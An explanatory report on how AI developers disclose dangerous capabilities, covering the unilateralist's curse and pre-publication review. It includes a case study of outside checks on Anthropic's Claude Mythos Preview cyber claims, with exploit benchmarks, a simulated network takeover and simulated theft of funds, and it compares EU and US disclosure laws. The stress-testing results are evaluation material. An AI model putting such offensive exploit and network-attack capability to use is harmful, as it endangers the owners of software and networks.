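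The regulator's belief stood at 27% after the warning. If a company with a real list would withhold it 95% of the time, and a bluffing company would never produce one, the missing list should lower that belief only to about 26%. A critic who treats the missing list as proof of a bluff wrongly assumes that the company could reveal it as safely as an apple seller could open a box.

This excuse applies only to the hazardous details. If the company knows how many flaws experts confirmed but withholds the number without giving a reason, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the number is unimpressive.

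Outside evaluators can judge whether a developer's warning is real or a bluff by reading the evidence privately, then publish only their conclusion. This leaves the developer with only the expense of the review and a small risk of a leak. A developer that won't show its evidence even to trusted evaluators can't justify its silence by the danger of publication, so outsiders should count that silence against it.

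The evaluator's confirmation is stronger evidence if the evaluator rarely confirms false dangers. Suppose it would confirm 90% of real dangers and 10% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the company's. Its confirmation would then raise the regulator's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 27% to 77%. If it would instead confirm 60% of false dangers, because it was careless or wanted another contract, the estimate would rise only to 36%.

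A company may also gain from letting someone else make the announcement. In a model by Harbaugh and To (2005), listeners have private information about the person reporting good news. Among people with good news, the least impressive have the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can make a person look worse. Disclosure by a third party avoids this problem. An evaluator's report on an AI model would similarly spare the developer from looking too eager to publicise the model's power.

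Grossman showed that a warranty can take the place of proof when buyers cannot check quality at all. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars would lose money by promising to pay for breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly commit itself to a result that others can observe. The hospital company might predict that software makers will confirm at least 30 of its 40 reported flaws within 90 days. If they confirmed only five, everyone could see that the warning was exaggerated. The company would lose only its reputation, however, whereas a car maker would have to pay.

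### The unilateralist's curse

Even when a warning is accurate, somebody has to decide what to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it decides for the whole group, even if they all want what is best for everyone. A bad action is therefore more likely when more people are able to take it.

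"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it, so the four governments' restraint no longer kept it secret.

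In the mathematical version, each of N developers estimates the value of releasing a model, and each estimate contains a random error. If p is the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the release would do moderate harm, equal in size to one standard deviation of the developers' errors. Then p is about 16%.

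| Developers able to release the model | Chance that at least one does so by mistake |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes. If all five developers made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16%. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a company may release a model for profit even if it expects the public to be worse off.

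A developer who knows about the curse can partly correct for it by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and a developer's errors in estimating their value are as large as the typical differences in value between them. If there is only one developer, it should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two developers, the estimate should exceed 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses that the curse is not an inevitable flaw of collective action, since rational people who understand their situation suffer less from it.

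### Whether the curse applies to withholding

If five developers have equivalent models, one developer's decision to withhold keeps the capability from the public only while the other four also withhold, so the curse works against withholding. An overcautious developer also does little lasting damage. If a release would be as beneficial as the one in the table is harmful, the chance that all five would mistakenly withhold is about one in 10,000. Something like this happened with GPT-2, when two students released a comparable model while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

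A developer with a unique model can withhold it from everyone. The unilateralist's curse does not apply, because nobody else has the power to act, but this also means nobody else can correct the developer's mistakes. The concern is then that one company has too much control, which is closer to what EFF feared.

The curse applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Suppose an AI company sends its risk analysis to five reviewers and lets each veto publication. If publication would be moderately beneficial, the chance that at least one reviewer blocks it by mistake is 58%. If the reviewers decide by majority and make independent errors, the chance of wrongly blocking it falls to about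 3%. Majority voting would reduce mistaken publication by the same amount.

Warnings are subject to the unilateralist's curse too. If ten companies have similar models, the most alarmed company will probably issue a warning first, and its estimate of the danger is likely to be too high. Anyone who hears only one warning should ask why the other nine companies have said nothing. They may have looked and found no danger, or they may be protecting their sales.

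### The objection from whistleblowers

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people in this position should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the curse. They could pool their information, adjust their own estimates, or let the group decide even if they still disagree. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

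Some people whose actions are now viewed favorably seem to have acted wrongly under the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes the original paper's admission that following the principle might not have improved history overall.

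Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a few rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight. For AI, the Ellsberg case is a good reason not to count only the votes of those who have the information. If AI companies alone voted on whether an employee should reveal a danger, the people whom the danger might harm would have no vote.

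### Leaving the decision to the developer

A developer acting alone can decide quickly, and it knows more about the model than anyone else. But it also has all the motives described above, and outsiders may never learn what it considered. Letting a developer decide alone is easier to defend for a short emergency delay than for an indefinite delay or an irreversible release.

Peer consultation, which EFF wanted for GPT-2, would give the developer other people's estimates of the risk before it acts. Its value depends on who is consulted, since experts who share the developer's assumptions will repeat its mistakes, and a rival company might recommend withholding a product to protect its own from competition. The developer also has to tell its peers about the danger, which may be the information it is trying to contain.

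Discussion does not always produce agreement, either. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disputes over openness to different beliefs about the risks, whether withholding works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Two experts could agree that GPT-2 was nearly harmless and still disagree about withholding it, because one expected the field to need the practice soon.

### Review before publication

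Many AI researchers already supported some form of review in 2019. Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They responded in September and October, when OpenAI had released three of its four GPT-2 models. When asked whether research institutions should review work before publication, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

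The survey described this review as a serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing, so the result is not evidence that 59% would let a reviewer block a paper. Of the respondents, 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Many researchers thus already treated sharing a paper's content and sharing the means to use it as separate decisions.

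Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and the sample may underrepresent people who build products. The answers also predate language models that can find software flaws, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think in 2026.

Partnership on AI made six recommendations two years after the GPT-2 announcement:

- Researchers should report their work's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences, and how much computing it used.
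- They should make discussion of harmful consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review those consequences early, while a project can still change.
- They should commend researchers who identify possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should check in peer review how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
- They should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to decide whether a paper is too risky and whether there is a safer way to publish it.

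The last two recommendations are separate because authors will learn to hide risks if admitting them gets a paper rejected. Peer reviewers should therefore reward a thorough discussion of risks, while a different group decides whether the paper is safe to publish. This group can read a full account of possible misuse even if the public gets a redacted one. The computing figure would help this group estimate how many others could repeat the work, as Howard did for GPT-2.

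Conferences have some power to enforce such rules. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after consulting ethics advisers. But a company can instead announce its model on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Partnership on AI encouraged the field to explore an advisory board like the one that reviewed the bird flu papers, but noted that a national board could not handle a global field.

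### Safety as a pretext

Reviewers can also misuse the power to withhold research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which draws on two workshops held with the Partnership on AI, warned that people with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a pretext for suppressing research into its risks. Unlike developers who hype a danger, they would be invoking safety to hide one. The institute also feared that reviewers might exaggerate the harms of work by marginalised researchers to block its publication.

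Partnership on AI acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish a company's legitimate concern about harm from an effort to protect valuable technology. Evidence about motives rarely settles the matter for outsiders, so rules that let others challenge the decision are more useful.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, and an appeal to a second committee for researchers who suspect discrimination. For some papers, a precise reason might reveal the dangerous idea, so the list could give a general reason and the appeal committee could read the full one in private.

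The choice of reviewers would affect whether researchers accepted their decisions. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in an earlier survey. The organisations that researchers trusted most had relatively little influence over how companies developed AI.

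## Claude Mythos Preview: what outsiders could and could not check

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published far more evidence than OpenAI had with GPT-2. Critics still complained that they could not judge the danger. Over the next few months, a government institute, a rival company, an open-source maintainer and a research group each checked some of Anthropic's claims.

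### What Anthropic claimed and released

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not. It announced that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic released three main documents that day. One, the 244-page *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), reports tests of the model's abilities and safety. Another, a technical post titled *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), explains how Anthropic's researchers searched for flaws and describes several that maintainers had already patched.

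The third document set out the terms of Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic as launch partners, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

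Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else, along with the details of nearly all the flaws. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been patched, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that leaving out the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of some of the withheld reports as commitments, which Anthropic later collected in its ledger.

Even so, outsiders had more to examine than they'd had with GPT-2 in February 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* concluded that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had backed its decision with concrete findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because OpenBSD's developers had patched it, anyone with the right skills could read the old code and confirm the flaw.

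### A decision outside the company's policy

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking ability. However, it stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules it uses to assess catastrophic risks from its models. Under that policy, Anthropic had considered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against people's wishes, and the automation of research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

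A company is free to be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders could not compare this decision with a rule Anthropic had published beforehand. The documents of 7 April also did not specify which test results would have led Anthropic to release the model. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well those safeguards would have to work.

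The system card's chapter on cyberattacks also lacks the parts of a risk analysis that connect a capability to harm. It doesn't identify which attackers Anthropic had in mind or estimate what they could already do with other tools, and it includes no uplift trials, whereas the chapter on biological risks includes two.

### Seven pages on cyberattacks

The cyber chapter takes up seven of the 244 pages and describes three of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic used 35 puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was now too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in real software and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

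The third test used an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in it, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. Mythos Preview made five attempts to build an exploit from each category. It succeeded completely in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic disclosed two important qualifications to this result. It had tested only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines an attack) or other layers of defence. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since fixed. When Anthropic removed crashes from those two flaws in a second version of the test, complete successes fell to 4.4%, according to *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a scathing post on the security blog flyingpenguin. The post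 took the figure from one of the card's charts.

The blog overstates the case when it treats this drop as proof that Mythos Preview was hardly better than earlier models. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and Mythos Preview recognised the two best ones and exploited them reliably. But 72.4% is not the share of flaws that it could exploit. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

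flyingpenguin also pointed out that the cyber chapter contains no count of the flaws the model had found, no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. The word "thousands" occurs once in the card, in a passage about something else. Anthropic had put the count in its announcement and technical post instead, so the complaint about the count is partly about where it appeared. The other two omissions are more serious.

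### Khlaaf's missing facts

Heidy Khlaaf, whom the AI Now Institute's *Press* page identifies as that research group's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this criticism. She posted it on the social network X, and Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) reported it the following week. Khlaaf wanted three facts that she thought readers needed to assess the claim of thousands of flaws:

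- how often the model reported a flaw that was not real
- how it compared with existing security tools
- how much manual review by people the work had required.

She told Mashable that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language" and suggested it might be trying to attract investment. Mashable repeatedly asked Anthropic for a response and received none.

The technical post partly answered each question. On false positives, contractors had checked 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues projected from this that, if the pattern held, the remaining findings would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

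That is a large projection from a small sample, which is probably unrepresentative because Anthropic first sent the contractors the findings it considered most severe. Agreement about severity also does not measure the false-positive rate, and the post did not give the number of reports that reviewers had rejected as mistaken. The contractors had a high rate of agreement with Claude, but maintainers who later rated flaws in their own software judged far fewer of them severe than Claude had.

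The evidence was better for errors in how a program uses memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. The researchers had not yet seen a false positive among such findings in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They acknowledged that they had no comparable check for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

The post's evidence about existing tools consisted of examples and comparisons with Anthropic's own models. An automated testing tool had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. This example shows that the model could find a flaw that one tool had missed, but not how many of the thousands of flaws a good scanner or another company's model would have found.

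In its most systematic comparison, Anthropic ran its models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with about 250 to 275 for each of two earlier Claude models. It also took complete control of ten programs, which neither earlier model did. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat this test. Mythos Preview also had five times the price per token of Opus 4.6. If both models used similar numbers of tokens, Mythos Preview found fewer crashes per dollar, though its worst ones were much more dangerous.

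The researchers reported that the model found almost every flaw without help after an initial instruction. A second copy of the model filtered out trivial findings, and contractors validated each report before it went to a maintainer. The post included some computing costs but not the number of hours the contractors worked. For example, the thousand runs on OpenBSD that found the old flaw and several dozen other problems cost under $20,000.

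Publishing the number of rejected reports or the hours of review would not have helped an attacker, so the need to protect unpatched software does not explain why these figures were left out.

Other critics doubted the size of the advance. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that the test with sandboxing off was too easy, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told The Tech Report, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that many smaller models were just as capable. Several outsiders tested these objections.

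### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute published independent tests of Mythos Preview itself about a week after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had given the model to government testers, though not to researchers in general, so Khlaaf's earlier complaint that it had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation was inaccurate.

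The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many, so the institute also used a simulated company network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

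With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it neared the cap, so an attacker with more money might do better.

In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

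Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the attempt showed little about its ability to attack that kind of equipment.

The institute could do this work only because Anthropic gave it access. But its simulations were not designed to count unknown flaws in widely used software, so they could not confirm the figure of thousands.

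### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

Stanislav Fort needed no access to Mythos Preview for *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which he tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He works for AISLE, which offers its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, so he had a commercial reason to show that defenders could manage without Mythos Preview.

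The most prominent was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take over a server. Fort took the one function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did, and asked eight models to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

This was a much easier task than Mythos Preview's, because Fort's models started with the right piece of code, while Mythos Preview had scanned hundreds of files before it found the flaw. Fort anticipated this objection. He argued that a well-designed system narrows the search anyway, and Anthropic's own set-up had ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws. He also acknowledged that he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

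A reader named Chase Brower then found a bigger problem when he gave one of the small models the repaired function and it still reported a flaw. On 9 April, Fort published a fuller test in which each model examined the faulty code three times and the repaired code three times. All six models in his results found the real flaw every time, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs, and only one model was right in every run.

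The original score of eight out of eight is weak evidence of skill, because a model that flagged every function as dangerous would have scored the same. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognise. One small model identified the whole problem from the isolated code, while another classified the code as secure.

Fort's experiment weakens the idea that only Mythos Preview could recognise such flaws. It also suggests that the scarce skills are searching a large program, which his test left out, and rejecting false alarms, which the small models did badly. Fort could run the experiment because Anthropic had published a patched flaw. He published his prompts and the models' answers, so others could inspect how he reached his results.

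### One flaw in curl

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a rare comparison between Mythos Preview and existing tools. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and its developers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity security flaw and reported four others that were false positives, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that measures AI progress.

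Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, gave a more favourable impression of the report's accuracy in a 2026 post on his own site, daniel.haxx.se, writing that it described about twenty bugs very well, with "barely any false positives". He was apparently counting ordinary bugs, whereas the four errors were among the five findings presented as security flaws. The false-positive rate depends heavily on which findings are counted, so a developer that publishes one has to define what it covers.

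Stenberg also wrote that the earlier AI tools had each led to more fixes than Mythos Preview, and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than they did. But those tools ran first, when there were easier flaws left to find. The result suggests that Mythos Preview adds little for a program whose maintainers already use AI scanners, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that nobody has scanned.

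### Reports from Glasswing partners and security companies

A penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with their owners' permission) argued in the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that the curl case was not decisive, because Firefox's developers and the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported the opposite. Firefox had more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to a summary of Mozilla's report in the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model did not find any new kinds of flaw.

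Palo Alto Networks reported that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it also used OpenAI's models, so readers cannot credit the result to Mythos Preview alone. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that AI models in general produced many speculative reports that waste reviewers' time. It described Mythos Preview as a clear improvement, particularly at combining several flaws into a working demonstration.

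The security company Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing the model. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the results to a combination of the model, software built to direct it, information about the code, and expert oversight. This is close to Fort's conclusion and is relevant to Khlaaf's question about human review. If experts have to build and supervise the system, a beginner with the same model may achieve much less.

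One company, Semgrep, did publish an error rate. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested a Mythos model on one type of flaw, which lets a user open records belonging to someone else. The model found 20 of 144 real flaws, and 80% of its reports were correct, which implies about five false alarms. Semgrep sells a competing product. It cautioned that it had scored Mythos with an AI judge and the other systems by fixed rules. The model was also looking for many types of flaw at once, so it may have missed some that a narrower search would have found.

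The partners received free use of the model and may have wanted to keep their access, so their praise deserves somewhat less weight than their complaints. Their reports still describe what happened when named organisations ran the model on their own software, which the system card did not.

### Anthropic's exploit tests in May

The Firefox test had not shown whether Mythos Preview could exploit a wide range of flaws or only a couple of easy ones. On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on three harder tests.

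ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, and has to build an exploit with V8's sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained complete control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any flaw under the same conditions, though one did with two flaws when using its own special software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, then gave the results and complete records to the test's developers, who verified them.

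ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in several kinds of software, including the Linux operating system. With security defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Anthropic ran these trials too. The test's developers, from four universities and institutes, told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way.

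Anthropic helped create the third test, SCONE-bench. It used 12 programs that manage digital money and that criminals had attacked after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million and was the only model to exploit all 12. Cheng and colleagues published the test's software and data, so others could run it on any model they had access to.

These results answer part of the objection to the Firefox test. An advantage of 157 to 15 across hundreds of flaws cannot come from two easy ones. ExploitBench also kept an important defence switched on, which weakens Marcus's complaint about sandboxing. But ExploitBench and ExploitGym gave the model information about each flaw, so they measured how well it could exploit a known one. An attacker targeting a browser or an operating system would first have to find a flaw. SCONE-bench did require the model to find the flaw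 itself, but only in 12 programs of one kind.

### Epoch AI's estimate

On 11 June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into an index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

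There were two versions of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI said was why sceptics had argued that it was about equal to GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one in April. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models. The stronger version was the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's industrial network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who saw only the institute's first report would have underestimated the model that partners were using.

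Epoch AI used public evidence for its index, so it did not need to run Mythos Preview. Its analysis was independent, but some of the evidence came from Anthropic and other developers, who had tested their own models.

Its conclusion about finding flaws was more cautious. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Spending on the search had risen at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of use of the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A company that spends ten times as much on scanning will probably find many more flaws even with last year's model.

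There were also signs that earlier models were good at finding flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer quoted by The Decoder, had noticed a sudden change in AI-written reports, which had previously often been obviously wrong. Epoch AI attributed most of Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws to fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. To settle the question, someone would have to run several models on the same unscanned code with the same budget.

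On Khlaaf's second question, Mythos Preview was much better than other models at writing exploits, but by June nobody had established how much better it was at finding flaws for the same money.

### From June to November

Anthropic then widened access, adding 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June (Pearl, 2026, *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which it called a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use" (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Releases a Safer Version of Its ‘Too Dangerous’ Mythos AI*). Fable 5 gave ordinary researchers a related model to test, but its filters blocked the hacking requests they most needed to try.

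On 6 October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single group of members with three levels of access, which security professionals could apply for. This let more people run the successor models with fewer restrictions, but it did not make Mythos Preview's April findings easier to verify. Verification still depended on maintainers fixing the flaws and Anthropic releasing its reports.

The 629 patches that Anthropic knew of by 2 November are good evidence that its models found hundreds of problems worth fixing. The much larger number of reports is weaker evidence for the original claim, because outsiders had not checked most of them and some described findings made after April.

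### Access, publication and the remaining gaps

People needed access to Claude Mythos Preview, or someone with access to run it for them, to measure how it performed on a simulated network, on curl or on a partner's own code. Producing the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results also required access, although ExploitBench's developers could verify the records afterwards without using the model.

Outsiders could do other checks using only published material. Fort needed a patched flaw that he could show to other models. The critics who noticed the two Firefox flaws and the missing false-positive rate needed only the system card. These checks took little time or effort, and they corrected the most common misreadings on both sides.

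A tester with access to the model could estimate how much it helps a beginner only by running an uplift study. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers without security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. They did not report how often this failed or how the engineers would have done with another model. Testers also could not learn Anthropic's assumptions about the number of attackers, or its threshold for release, by testing the model.

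| Claim | Evidence Anthropic published | Outside check | Result | What remained unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model found thousands of serious flaws | Patched examples, hashes and 198 reports checked by contractors | Maintainers read the reports sent to them; no access needed | 629 patches by November, for flaws found by several models | How many of the April findings were real, and how severe they were |
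| It finds flaws better than earlier tools | Very old flaws that other tools had missed, and comparisons with earlier Claude models | curl, with access through others; Fort, from publication alone | One low-severity flaw in curl; small models recognised a showcased flaw but often flagged repaired code too | How many flaws each tool finds in the same code for the same money |
| It turns flaws into working exploits | The Firefox test, then three harder tests in May | ExploitBench's developers verified Anthropic's records; Epoch AI used published scores | Success with 21 of 41 flaws; about seven months ahead of trend | How often it succeeds against browsers and operating systems when it has to find the flaw first and every defence is on |
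| It can attack a whole network | Results from unnamed outside testers | AI Security Institute, with access | A 32-step attack finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Whether it can beat active defenders |
| People without security training can use it to write exploits | Anecdotes about Anthropic's engineers | None of the tests above | No measurement | How much it adds to what a beginner could already do |
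| General release would have been too risky in April | A description of the danger and of planned safeguards | None could settle it | No measurement | Likely attackers, expected harm and the threshold for release |

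## What laws and company policies require developers to publish

Anthropic published hundreds of pages about Claude Mythos Preview, and critics found many of the gaps in its case by reading them. The law now requires some of this disclosure, and the rest was voluntary. The European Union and California already make the largest developers report on dangerous models, New York's rules start in January 2027, and Illinois will add mandatory audits in 2028. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for models that companies release, so they are poorly suited to a model that a company announces is dangerous and then withholds.

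### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model. It puts heavier duties on the few whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. Providers can show that they are meeting those duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups behind its safety and security chapter.

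The American statutes are California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share much of their wording.

| | EU (Code signatories) | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | As in California, if the model has a link to the state | As in California |
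| What triggers the main report | Placing the model on the EU market | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| What the public gets | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | A safety framework and a report on each deployed model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What only an authority gets | The full framework and model report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | As in California | As in California |
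| What the developer may remove from the public version | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information | Details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | As in California | As in California |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The Attorney General, by suing | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | A private auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue |
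| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audits in January 2028 |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Training GPT-2 took far fewer operations than either threshold, so none of these reporting rules for advanced models would have applied to OpenAI in 2019.

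The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The states fine only large developers for failing to publish. A start-up that trains a large enough model must still publish a basic report, but the state laws set no penalty if it doesn't.

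### What an American report contains

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Much of the content is administrative: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

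*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes New York's frameworks and reports as identical to California's, though the wording differs slightly. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare companies.

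The statutes don't specify what makes a summary adequate. A company does not have to give error rates, describe how hard its testers tried, or compare the model with what attackers can already do. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them, so a few sentences for each assessment might be enough to comply.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the reports further. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

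- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

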